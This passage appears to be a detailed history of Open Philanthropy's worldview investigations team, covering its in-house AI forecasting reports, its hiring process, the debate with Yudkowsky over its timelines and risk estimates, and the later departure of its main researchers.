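There is a serious case for the rules of thumb, and Cotra accepted most of it. Working out a view of each research direction takes months of reading and conversation, and the funder makes fewer grants in the meantime. Well-informed people will still disagree afterward, so the funder will probably spread its money among several approaches anyway. But in her experience, working out these views changed the details of her decisions and let her help researchers find the version of an idea that best served her goals.

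She tested this approach with a narrow call for benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI agents do realistic, difficult tasks. The call led to about $25 million in grants, and she was fairly happy with the result. She acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much with far less effort by picking the easiest opportunities in ten different areas.

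## Why did the funder do the research itself instead of paying others to?

Open Philanthropy usually worked by finding people who could do a job and recommending a grant. At first, Karnofsky left open the possibility of handling its own questions about AI the same way. In his review of 2018, he guessed that the staff would write the reports, but said contractors or grantees might write them instead. He also considered publishing recorded conversations about the arguments on each side, or summaries of those conversations.

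In the end, staff wrote the main reports. In his 2018 and 2019 reviews, Karnofsky did not explain this choice or compare the cost or quality of in-house research with that of paying others. The only explanation from the time is his remark about why the work was so hard. Carlsmith and Cotra gave the others years later, when they already knew how the reports had turned out. Such recollections can make a choice look more deliberate than it was.

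### Questions that belonged to no discipline

By the end of 2019 the work had proved "significantly more challenging than expected", in Karnofsky's words. Most of the questions drew on several fields but didn't fit the focus or methods of any one. An analyst had to learn several large literatures, knowing they would never be a true expert in any, and spend a lot of time getting feedback from experts. They also had to keep deciding which sub-questions to study thoroughly and which to look at quickly.

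He thought the closest thing to a finished example was Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for Open Philanthropy on moral patienthood. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for their own sake. To judge whether a chicken or a fish is one, Muehlhauser had to combine philosophy, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

The reports on AI fit the same description. Carlsmith needed neuroscience, physics and computer engineering to estimate how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, and Cotra also needed machine learning and the economics of computer chips. A neuroscientist would have had little professional reason to write Carlsmith's report, because it answers a question about machines. So Open Philanthropy could not have gotten an existing answer from a university department.

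Karnofsky said the work was slow because it required reading several literatures, but that only partly justifies doing it in-house. A contractor given two years to read would have been in the same position. Carlsmith himself had trained in philosophy and learned the neuroscience as he went.

A better reason to use staff is that they knew which sub-questions mattered. Open Philanthropy cared mostly about the chance that transformative AI would arrive within a couple of decades. An analyst who knew this could spend extra time on early arrival and ignore the difference between 2060 and 2070. A contractor could have asked for guidance, but answering would have taken the time of someone who understood the decision. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she had often tried to get other people to write up her ideas, but it never worked because editing their drafts usually took longer than writing it herself.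 She blamed her own perfectionism, so her experience may not generalise. Still, it illustrates how time-consuming it is to delegate work without being able to fully specify a good result.

The team did use outside expertise in smaller amounts. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about the brain, and Soares was among the reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI. So staff chose the questions and wrote the answers, while outsiders supplied facts and objections.

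### Who else could have done it?

Two organisations were already doing similar work around 2019. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at the University of Oxford, studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Open Philanthropy was one of its funders. AI Impacts, a small project led by Katja Grace, collected evidence about how AI might develop.

AI Impacts was already producing one of the formats Karnofsky had listed. In its 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Robert Long interviewed Shah, an AI safety researcher, about why he was less worried than some of his colleagues. Long wanted to focus on factual disagreements rather than ethical ones. The first factual reason Shah gave was that AI would probably improve gradually, letting people correct its faults along the way. A funder could have paid for dozens of such conversations at little cost. Each would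 have shown how one person thought, but somebody would still have had to decide how much each reason should change the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had also made forecasts. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher there, asked well-known colleagues, though not Bostrom, to draw a curve showing how likely artificial general intelligence was to exist by each future year. Nobody saw the others' curves during the exercise. The eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with five between 2032 and 2035, and the middle of the eight was 2034. Ord described the exercise in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), a post that criticised Open Philanthropy's research.

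Three years later, Cotra's report gave a median of about 2050. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s, Open Philanthropy would have got a better date by asking the institute's staff to draw curves than by paying an analyst to write a long report. But the two dates refer to different events, and Cotra's standard, a tenfold rise in economic growth, is much more demanding than most definitions of general intelligence. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on the post, thought in December 2025 that a median of around 2050 was still reasonable for her definition, and gave his own as about 2045.

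The curves also came without supporting arguments. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate already had this weakness, and a second number from another group of colleagues would not have fixed it.

For her forecast, Cotra needed to know how quickly improved algorithms reduce the computation a task requires, but she knew of little research on this. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who reran six image-recognition systems to measure the improvement. The only other systematic attempt she knew of was Grace's, published in 2013, though she had not searched the literature thoroughly. A funder that wanted more research of this kind would have had to pay somebody to start doing it.

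Open Philanthropy had experience paying others to do research, having launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology with a five-year grant. A similar grant could have created an institute for forecasting AI, but Karnofsky didn't mention such a plan in any of his reviews. Finding a director and hiring researchers might have taken a year or two, and the funder would then have had less say over what they studied. But Open Philanthropy had a lot of money and few staff. Karnofsky counted just over 40 employees at the end of 2019, and the organisation was holding back capital because it could not yet spend it well. A funder in this position has good reason to pay other people to do research, even at a higher price, and save its own analysts for work that nobody else can do.

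### A report for readers who did not trust the staff

An outside institute could not easily explain what Open Philanthropy's staff believed and why. Carlsmith recalled an early meeting about the team's purpose. He wrote that a key goal was for a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff or their advisers to be able to understand the staff's views about AI, and then either accept those views or tell the staff where they were going wrong.

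The team modeled its work on GiveWell's public write-ups, such as those on charities that distribute bednets against malaria. People who care a great deal about malaria can work through the whole analysis, and others can "spot-check" it by examining a few claims closely to judge how far to trust the rest. Carlsmith wrote that the team knew most of Open Philanthropy's audience would do neither. The staff were betting that making the work checkable would keep their own thinking honest and improve the wider debate.

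The comparison with GiveWell is imperfect. GiveWell can cite trials that counted deaths and records of what nets cost, so a reader who checks one figure learns something about how carefully the others were chosen. In the AI reports, a reader can check the number of synapses in the brain or the price of a chip, but nobody can look up the probability that safe AI systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones. A reader who finds that Carlsmith handled the synapse count carefully learns little about his 40% for that premise.

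A sceptical reader can still see exactly where they disagree, as Kokotajlo's use of Cotra's report shows. He wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had changed each input in her spreadsheet to the value he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the post, objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably choosing the inputs to fit an opinion they already hold. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his opinion, although he agreed that intuition still played a central part. Yudkowsky is right that a model this flexible is weak evidence for any particular date. But Carlsmith wanted sceptical readers to be able to find the step they rejected, and Kokotajlo did that with Cotra's report.

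The case for using staff depends on their reports describing the funder's own beliefs, because a contractor could only have explained the contractor's. The team's reports fell short of this. Cotra and Carlsmith both stated that their conclusions were not an institutional position. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion pointed out that the staff believed different things and changed over time, so it made no sense to speak of what Open Philanthropy "believed". Such differences are normal in a group of thoughtful people, and it was honest to acknowledge them. But they also mean that a critic who refuted Carlsmith might not have addressed the beliefs of whoever approved the next grant.

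A funder also has reasons to keep quiet that a research institute lacks. One commenter on the LessWrong thread remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that discussing this openly would convince others that AI was worth building without convincing them that it was dangerous. This is an anonymous recollection of a confidential event, so it deserves limited weight. If it is accurate, some of the views that mattered most to Open Philanthropy would have been missing from the public debate.

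Cotra described a broader retreat from openness in her later interview with 80,000 Hours. In its early years Open Philanthropy had hoped to publish the grants it turned down, with explanations, and it did publish the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers as job candidates, but it gave up both. The pressure increased after 2023, as AI became a political subject. So many projects depended on Open Philanthropy's money that it had to avoid risks its grantees could take, and Cotra found it harder than they did to answer critics publicly. An independent institute with several funders could have spoken more freely.

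### Karnofsky wanted to understand it himself

Cotra attributed the in-house research to Karnofsky. She agreed with Robert Wiblin's suggestion that she had spent years on deep research because Karnofsky wanted to understand the ideas himself and thought this was healthy for the organisation. She said he had "a lot of drive and demand for really figuring out timelines", as well as takeoff speeds and how AI might take over the world. He liked to have answers to the ten best objections, and then answers to the replies. She thought that if somebody else had been in charge, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid a body such as the Future of Humanity Institute to do this thinking. She also mentioned Forethought, a newer organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

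This account is plausible, and it suggests that the choice reflected one leader's way of working more than a general policy for funders. People who write a report learn more than they put in it. Cotra said that after months on a research question she could predict what sceptics on both sides would say and hold a long conversation with either. Karnofsky drew on this knowledge by often arguing with her about the substance of her work. He could not have argued every week with the author of a commissioned report without hiring them.

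Cotra also argued that doing the research changes the details of a funder's decisions. She based this on the technical grants she made in 2023 and 2024, not on the reports on timelines. She joined the organisation in 2016 but first led on a grant in late 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed, and its charitable foundation could no longer pay hundreds of people it had promised money. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency support, and Cotra made about 50 grants in about six weeks. She had little time to investigate any of them deeply.

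For most of the team's productive years, one of its most knowledgeable members did not choose the AI grants. Her knowledge influenced those decisions indirectly, through Karnofsky and documents such as the 2021 call for proposals. Having its own researchers gave Open Philanthropy an advantage over using an outside institute only if senior people kept asking them questions, and most of those questions came from Karnofsky, who left in 2024.

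Wiblin suggested that Cotra had been a more natural grantee than grantmaker, and she agreed that she was drawn to doing research. If Open Philanthropy had given her a grant to study the same questions elsewhere, she might well have written much the same report.

### The price of doing it in-house

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, almost certainly Shah, estimated that each worldview investigation took more than a year, including a slow final stage in which staff collected expert reviews. Somebody who did much of the engineering for Davidson's report on takeoff speeds wrote that its basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results. He published the report two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

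Davidson had improved on Cotra's work, but because of the delay, people who relied on her published report could not see the correction until a year after the staff had it. The commenter thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she had not allowed for AI speeding up research before it became transformative. Davidson's model did allow for this.

It is less clear that outsiders would have been faster. Expert review takes months no matter who writes the report, and an academic journal could have taken longer. Open Philanthropy could have published drafts earlier without outsourcing the work, as it did with Cotra's.

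A second objection, which Cotra acknowledged about technical grants, is that the answers stay uncertain after months of thought and the funder spreads its money anyway. This objection also has some force for timelines, since her forecast did little to change the allocation Open Philanthropy had already chosen.

But this is a reason to do less research, and it applies equally to a commissioned report that reaches the same uncertain answer. The specific drawback of working in-house was that it took up the time of a few analysts and of the chief executive who argued with them. Karnofsky called the work "a very hard area to hire for", and few people could have replaced them.

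### What Open Philanthropy did pay outsiders for

Open Philanthropy also continued to pay others for research. In 2022 it began to support Epoch AI, a new organisation that measures trends such as the growth in computation used to train AI systems. Cotra had struggled to find this kind of data two years earlier. The grant was in some ways an obvious one, because the questions were well defined, other people could check the answers, and the data were useful to forecasters whether or not they agreed with the funder. It was harder to delegate decisions about what the data implied for a budget.

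In 2023 Open Philanthropy tried another method, the AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays on when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. This was a direct way to pursue Karnofsky's 2018 hope that critics would change the staff's minds. The judges did not require an essay to be wholly persuasive and accepted that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

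Yudkowsky saw the results as proof that the contest was a show of open-mindedness. In the LessWrong thread he wrote that the organisers had predictably given all the money to people who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, while events moved in the other direction. The list of winners gives him some support, since one of the top prizes went to three economists who argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI within 30 years. But the judges could reward an essay without accepting its conclusion, and they could choose only among the essays people sent in. If the funder was complacent about AI, as Yudkowsky believed, the contest did little to challenge that, because almost all the objections it produced were to the funder's worries.

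He thought that paying forecasters had failed for a similar reason. He claimed that a funder could hire "superforecasters", people with excellent records in prediction contests, and be told that AI had a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter assumed he meant a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022, but in its published results the superforecasters gave AI at least a 5% chance of winning the medal by that year. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament.

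The same commenter offered a better test of whether forecasters echo their funders. In 2020 Cotra had projected that someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy should have given much higher numbers. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's technical advisers from 2016, had also commissioned forecasts of AI progress, and those turned out far too low as well.

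This comparison favours the in-house team, because an analyst who had long studied the subject did much better on the cost of training than a group of skilled generalists. It is weaker evidence about specialists outside the organisation, such as the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, whose dates were earlier than Cotra's.

### Did two reports set the views of a whole field?

Publishing research under a large funder's name can affect people who want its money. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, made this his central complaint in a December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

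He accused Open Philanthropy of reaching bad beliefs through bad reasoning, letting those beliefs control its funding, and promoting them at the expense of better ones. His examples were Cotra's median of about 30 years and Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe. He recalled staff members telling him in person that the two reports represented the funder's view, and that his institute's chances of support would depend on roughly those premises. He did not think it mattered that some employees had disagreed in conversation. He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled large sums, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views.

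Shah, if he was the commenter, accepted part of this. According to his profile, he did his doctorate at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded. He wrote that "about 30 years" and "about 10%" were fair if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, although they left out a great deal. He denied that the staff had set out to promote these numbers. He also doubted that the numbers had much effect on technical grants, since people who work on AI risk almost always prepare for short timelines. They have more influence if AI comes early, when few others are ready for it.

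Another reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, also discussed money. He had the impression that most of the funder's spending on AI safety had been aimed at cases in which AI came within 30 years or the risk was above 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI would have ranked lower without the 10% estimate. Many of the staff also held more worried views than those in the reports. Shlegeris had thought Carlsmith's paper silly at the time, and believed that most people making grants to reduce AI risk had put the danger higher than Carlsmith did.

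A funder can expect transformative AI to arrive late and still spend as if it were coming early. Suppose a grant does ten times as much good (an invented figure) if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as it does otherwise. Cotra puts the probability of arrival by 2036 at 15%. The early case then contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected good, and the later case contributes 0.85. About 64% of the expected benefit comes from an outcome the funder considers unlikely, so a median forecast of 2050 is a poor guide to how it spent its money.

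Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and compared Open Philanthropy to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who interrupts the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance of sinking within the week. He thought researchers who take money from a funder with mild beliefs about AI risk end up writing papers that do more harm than good. He attributed this partly to the funder selecting people who agree with it and partly to grantees knowing who pays them, but he did not estimate the size of either effect.

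The timing of grants does not help him much. One commenter cited a grant to his institute, which Open Philanthropy set at $500,000 after considering as much as $1.5 million, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. But Open Philanthropy made that grant in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, so the reports cannot have caused its scepticism about the institute.

Karnofsky's views also differed from Carlsmith's estimate. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. A reply in the LessWrong thread, apparently by Karnofsky, confirmed that he had held this position for most of the period. By Yudkowsky's test, this is public dissent by the most senior person involved, although Yudkowsky considered a lower bound of 10% useless to anyone trying to raise the alarm.

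On the Effective Altruism Forum, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who did not fully agree with the reports, still thought them a good step because they let people argue in detail. He accepted that it was awkward for them to come from staff at a big funder, but considered this a secondary problem. Yudkowsky replied that he did not doubt the staff's good faith. He thought it was hard to form beliefs about AI without being swayed by what pleases one's funders and friends, and that Open Philanthropy had not recognised how hard it was.

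His objection would apply to a commissioned institute too, since its researchers would also have wanted to please whoever paid them. Publishing in-house also makes it easier for grantees to adopt the funder's opinions, which the commenter who was probably Shah said worried Open Philanthropy's staff a good deal. While he was at Berkeley, one of them declined to tell him what they believed about some question because they did not want grantees to fit their work to the funder's beliefs. He found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to be so easily led. He also noticed that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, and guessed that they did so more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money. If so, an employee's silence in a meeting could do little to prevent it, because applicants could read Cotra's and Carlsmith's numbers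 online.

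## Who did the work, and why was it hard to staff?

Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson wrote nearly all of the team's public reports on AI in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had hoped for a larger team. It spent most of 2018 recruiting researchers, and in early 2019 Karnofsky announced that worldview investigations would be a major priority for the new analysts.

### A year of hiring

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy advertised for "generalist" research analysts to work on whatever questions the organisation thought most important. The next month Karnofsky answered applicants' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. An analyst might review studies of a disease, think about the ethics of population size, or check on an organisation that had received a grant. Karnofsky expected most newcomers to try both cause prioritization and grant investigation before specialising. He also warned that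 the work was often solitary and consisted mostly of reading, writing and one-to-one meetings, and that some earlier analysts had not done well enough to advance as they wished.

Muehlhauser led the search. In March 2019 Muehlhauser, in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, described four stages:

- a résumé screen;
- three remote work tests, for which applicants received payment;
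- an interview;
- a three-month trial in person, with a salary, health insurance and help with moving.

Open Philanthropy invited 17 applicants to the trial, and 12 took part, starting in September 2018. It hired four of them, plus one applicant who had done so well on the work tests that staff waived the trial. The 12 trialists worked 36 months in total, or nine months for each of the four hired, not counting supervisors' time. Trialists who did not get an offer received three months' severance pay.

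According to Muehlhauser, hiring was difficult because the staff could not yet judge candidates quickly or put them to work, not because good candidates were scarce. More than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. The staff usually could not tell whether a trialist suited the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could do it in much less than four to six weeks.

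The work tests were one reason hiring was difficult. Some came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years and knew what a good answer looked like, but they were less relevant to Open Philanthropy's work. A new test, in which applicants evaluated a possible grant, was closer to the job, but Muehlhauser thought it might have given too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas.

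The trial had similar problems. Nearly all the trialists estimated the likely impact of the farm animal welfare programme. Like forecasting AI, this required a number based on patchy evidence, but trialists could look at grants the programme had already made, while no transformative AI existed to examine. Trialists told the staff that the trial was more stressful than the staff had realised. They also had little idea how the staff would judge them, because there were few training materials and hardly any finished examples of the work.

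Muehlhauser thought that producing the materials and examples could take years. Open Philanthropy needed the examples to train its analysts, but writing them required trained analysts. The organisation decided against another trial on this scale in the near future, and planned instead to take a few people at a time and design a trial for each.

Personal connections mattered a great deal. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard of the job through several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none had come from cold outreach. Muehlhauser estimated that 26% of the 58, seven of the 17 people invited to the trial and three of the five hires might not have applied without encouragement from the staff. These are small numbers, and he included anyone with at least a 25% chance of not applying without that encouragement.

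Recruiting through the same networks was an awkward way to staff a team meant to open the funder's beliefs to outside criticism. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that he and his closest advisers might be in an echo chamber. Analysts hired from those networks were more likely to start with similar assumptions, even if they questioned them carefully.

### The people who joined

Levine (2019), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, introduced five people who had started research work in September 2018, the month the trial began. They are probably the five hires. Their early projects varied widely:

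- Carlsmith, previously a doctoral student in philosophy at New York University and a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute, was studying how fast the abilities of the most advanced AI systems would improve.
- Kathleen Finlinson, previously a doctoral student in applied mathematics, was comparing the history of computer hardware prices with progress in AI.
- Bastian Stern, who had a doctorate in philosophy and had worked as an investment analyst, was a contractor studying whether people could ever settle other solar systems.
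- Jacob Trefethen, who had co-founded a video app that Snapchat bought, was trying to estimate the social value of new drugs and technologies.
- Persis Eskander, a former analyst at the Australian Department of Defence, was working for the farm animal welfare programme on how to stop large-scale octopus farming.

Only two of the five projects were about AI, although the answer to Stern's question affects estimates of how large the future might be, and so how much weight long-termist giving deserves. Of the five people, only Carlsmith went on to write the team's public reports.

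Beckstead, who led the team at first, was a philosopher by training. He had joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst around 2015 and had since become a programme officer.

Cotra had arrived in the summer of 2016 from the University of California, Berkeley, where she studied computer science, helped run the effective altruism student group and taught a course on effective altruism. She thought that following GiveWell's research closely and explaining these ideas to others had helped her most in getting the job.

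Davidson, who started in January 2020, was the only research analyst Karnofsky counted as a new hire in his review of 2019. Levine (2020) wrote in *New Staff in Communications, Grants, Operations, Programs, and Research (2020)* that Davidson had a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford, had taught science at a British secondary school, and had worked as a data scientist for an education company. His job was to assess the arguments that transformative AI might arrive fairly soon and so help decide how much capital should go to AI. Carlsmith later took over from Beckstead as leader, and Lukas Finnveden, who would write with Davidson about AI-enabled coups, joined later.

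None of these people had made a career in machine learning, neuroscience or economics, the fields their reports drew on most. In her February 2021 question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra said that what qualified someone to forecast AI was "pretty chaotic and contingent". She thought that a quantitative background, knowledge of machine learning and familiarity with earlier arguments were often useful, but that none was clearly necessary or sufficient. Often, she thought, somebody simply came across a promising approach, wrote it up, and found that other people could build on it. This description gives a recruiter no way to identify such a person from a résumé.

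Several people contributed without belonging to the team. Karnofsky listed David Roodman's report on economic growth separately from the team's reports on timelines, and a later Open Philanthropy newsletter gives Roodman's job as senior adviser on choosing causes in global health and wellbeing. Muehlhauser wrote the 2017 report on moral patienthood, which was the closest thing the team had to an example to follow, but he later ran a separate grantmaking team. He still posted about the research on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, sharing tips for conducting worldview investigations in April 2022 and Roodman's thoughts on Cotra's biological anchors that September.

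### A year or more for one report

The reading alone covered several fields, but the job was manageable in principle because the report only had to be good enough for a decision. During the March 2018 question session, Muehlhauser contrasted this with academic research. Open Philanthropy wanted to inform its actions with as few resources as possible, so its researchers cut corners whenever more care seemed unlikely to change the conclusion.

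That rule is hard to follow because an analyst must guess which sub-questions could change the answer before studying them. In Cotra's report, for example, a mistake about horizon length probably mattered at least as much to her date as one about the brain's computing power, but she could only compare the two once she had a working model that included both.

Sub-questions also took longer than expected. Finlinson began her study by collecting old hardware prices, which turned out to be much harder than anyone had thought. She then had to use her judgement to estimate how "intelligent" various past systems were. Cotra said in 2021 that she had become better at resisting the urge to investigate sub-questions and at finding short cuts to the main answer, but that she still had a long way to go.

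Getting comments from experts also took time. Open Philanthropy's *Research & Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes seven conversations with academics, mostly neuroscientists, between 7 August and 17 September 2019. The academics include Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania. Two more conversations are dated 1 January 2019, which may be a placeholder. Carlsmith's report on the brain came out in September 2020, a year after the last of these conversations.

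Each expert knew far more about their own field than the analyst did. Cotra thought she would do her job significantly better if she cared less about whether experts would think her "dumb" for missing a consideration or making a mistake. She would judge more sensibly which points deserved more work, and write without stopping to qualify every claim. The reports were for sceptical readers, which must have made it harder to stop checking.

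Cotra started the timelines report in mid-2019 and released a draft in September 2020. Davidson's report on takeoff speeds also took more than a year after he had a basic model. Nobody could say exactly when such a report was finished, which Cotra found demoralizing, as she explained in her 80,000 Hours interview. An analyst could easily spend much longer than planned and still have an answer that was "hopelessly subjective and extremely easy to disagree with".

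She also thought that many new people could not start on the work quickly, because nobody had divided it into well-defined smaller problems. She wanted the world to invest much more in such research, but more money alone would not have removed this obstacle.

A finished report might make it easier for newcomers to contribute. Guille Costa, an intern, released a version of Cotra's model that treated a scaled-up GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as a separate hypothesis. If that hypothesis was correct and Cotra's other assumptions stayed the same, the median date for transformative AI moved to 2040. Costa had a clear task because Cotra had already built the model, while newcomers in 2018 had nothing like it to work on.

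Making grants was easier for newcomers to learn. Muehlhauser later wrote that he had hired four people for his own team straight from university, during graduate school or just after it. Within 18 months, all four had directed a great deal of money and contributed to the team's strategy. A worldview analyst might finish a single report in that time. A manager with one strong candidate and a vacancy in each job would have had an obvious reason to fill the grantmaking job first, though this comparison doesn't show that the grants did more good.

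### What the team planned and what it finished

Karnofsky's annual reviews make it possible to compare the team's plans with its results.

| Year | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Fairly thorough write-ups on one or two important beliefs by 2020, and a plan for enlarging the team | Three drafts in late stages, one new analyst, and modest progress towards a larger team |
| 2020 | Finish the three drafts | Carlsmith's report on the brain and Cotra's draft on timelines in September 2020, and Davidson's report on general intelligence in 2021 |
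| 2021 | Publish at least two more reports on transformative AI, covering timelines and risks | Davidson's report on economic growth and Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI |

The team roughly kept to its modest plans for reports. Karnofsky had not insisted on publication, so the first three reports went further than he required. They took most of two years, and the team had to set other questions aside to finish them. In April 2019 Carlsmith was studying how quickly frontier AI would improve, but the team then narrowed its work to timelines. Davidson published the team's main report on takeoff speed nearly four years after Carlsmith began looking at much the same question.

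The plan to enlarge the team went less well. Karnofsky reported that assignments were better defined by the end of 2019 than a year earlier, but Davidson was the only addition. In his review of 2020, he named nine people who had joined Open Philanthropy but did not say that any had joined this team.

The team was small partly by choice. Karnofsky had decided that hiring would not be a major focus in 2020, so the team's size is a poor measure of how many suitable people existed. Muehlhauser described a strong pool of applicants, which seems to conflict with Karnofsky's remark that people for this work were very hard to find. Both could be true if many applicants could have become good generalist analysts, but few could define a question that no one had answered before and work on it alone for a year. The organisation also had few people who could supervise new analysts. In 2018 Karnofsky expected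 experienced colleagues such as Cotra, Beckstead and Muehlhauser to manage them, but these colleagues also had their own research or grants to look after.

### The value of a year of healthy life

By 2021 the team had taken on a second subject, the values Open Philanthropy used to compare global health grants. One was the economic value of a disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

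A funder needs to put a dollar value on a DALY to compare grants that improve health with grants that raise incomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one $1 million grant prevents 1,000 DALYs, and another of the same size raises poor families' incomes by an amount the funder values at $70 million. If a DALY is worth $50,000, the health grant does $50 million of good and the income grant is better. At $100,000 per DALY, the health grant does $100 million of good and is better.

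Favaloro and his colleagues, on Berger's side of the organisation, also did some of this work. He told Levine in 2020 that his research on new causes required a method for valuing health against income, and that they were developing one as they went. Either group may have contributed to the higher value on saving lives that helped to justify the larger 2021 allocation to GiveWell's charities. Berger did not attribute the change to the worldview team, so the team's share of the credit is unclear.

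The team was also reviewing how far the benefits of economic growth spread beyond the people who first receive them. In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran an essay competition that listed related questions under the heading "Worldview Investigations". Open Philanthropy's *Measuring Non-Health, Non-Pecuniary Benefits* asked for a measure of something like freedom or empowerment, comparable to DALYs for health. A funder could use it to compare teaching girls to read in Ghana with improving women's political representation in Guinea.

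A second prompt was about which indirect effects a funder should count. Bednets reduce anaemia, which may raise fertility and eventually population size. Economic growth may lead people to eat more meat, causing more animal suffering. A funder who gives substantial weight to animals might therefore find some of the spillovers from growth harmful, and could not put a value on them without first deciding how much a chicken's life matters.

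## Why did the team disperse?

So few people wrote Open Philanthropy's worldview reports that a handful of departures emptied the team. Over about four years, all the main authors and Karnofsky left, one at a time, for six different employers. Karnofsky had wanted the research more than anyone.

| Person | Part in the research | Left | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | First leader of the team | By 2022 | FTX Foundation |
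| Holden Karnofsky | Started the research and argued with its authors | April 2024 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy institute |
| Tom Davidson | Reports on timelines, economic growth and takeoff speeds | Early 2025 | Forethought, a research organisation |
| Lukas Finnveden | Work on AI-enabled coups and on bargaining with misaligned AI | Summer 2025 | Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory |
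| Ajeya Cotra | Reports on timelines and AI takeover | 2025 | METR, which measures what AI systems can do |
| Joe Carlsmith | Reports on the brain, power-seeking and scheming; later leader of the team | End of October 2025 | Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models |

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that some of the longest-serving staff working on "big-picture AI strategy" had left the year before, naming Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith. He described this as a loss of colleagues rather than a decision to close a team. But in a footnote he listed "rebuilding an AI research team" as a potential priority for 2026, so he evidently thought the organisation no longer had one.

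### An empty post in AI safety

Beckstead was running the FTX Foundation by 2022. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that some of the staff who made Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants had gone there too, and that everyone who had worked on those grants had left by 2023.

FTX's collapse in November 2022 brought Cotra into grantmaking. Some of the people who applied for emergency grants had received only part of the money FTX's foundation had promised them, and others feared they would have to give it back. Cotra had sometimes thought she ought to try making grants, since they were Open Philanthropy's "core product", but she had always turned to a research project instead. According to Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra*, her former staff page, she had researched how to divide a budget among worldviews, the social value of an extra home in a city like San Francisco, and whether cage-free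 housing is really better for hens.

In late 2023 she took over the technical safety grants. She preferred to work out a view of each research direction, but this was slow and existing grants were coming up for renewal. For renewals, and for applicants who already knew the staff, she instead asked simple questions, such as whether the person had a good research record and wanted to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. She used the slower method for only a few subjects. That work led to the call for proposals for tests of AI agents, and to a companion call for other evidence about AI's effects, from randomised trials to surveys. The companion call led to another $2–3 million in grants.

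Cotra made a well-informed grantmaker, but her move left Open Philanthropy with one fewer full-time researcher. She did not blame the organisation, since she had asked for the job.

### After Karnofsky

Karnofsky stopped helping to run Open Philanthropy in July 2023 and left in April 2024, according to its notice of his departure. At Carnegie he planned to study which AI capabilities could lead to a global catastrophe and how to catch early warning signs of them. He no longer had much to do with grants and wanted to end any confusion about this, particularly because he was married to the president of a major AI company. Cotra dates his departure to 2023, probably because he stopped being her manager then.

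His absence affected Cotra more than the change of job did. She missed arguing with him about her work, and the leaders who remained had less time and knew less about AI. She wrote a long memo proposing that Open Philanthropy develop its own detailed views on safety research, and hoped the leaders would argue with her about it. They had some doubts but told her she could go ahead if she wanted. She liked to feel connected to what she called the "central brain" of an organisation, but felt as if she were running a small business in which Open Philanthropy had invested money and little attention. She said demand for her kind of research had "evaporated a little bit at the leadership level".

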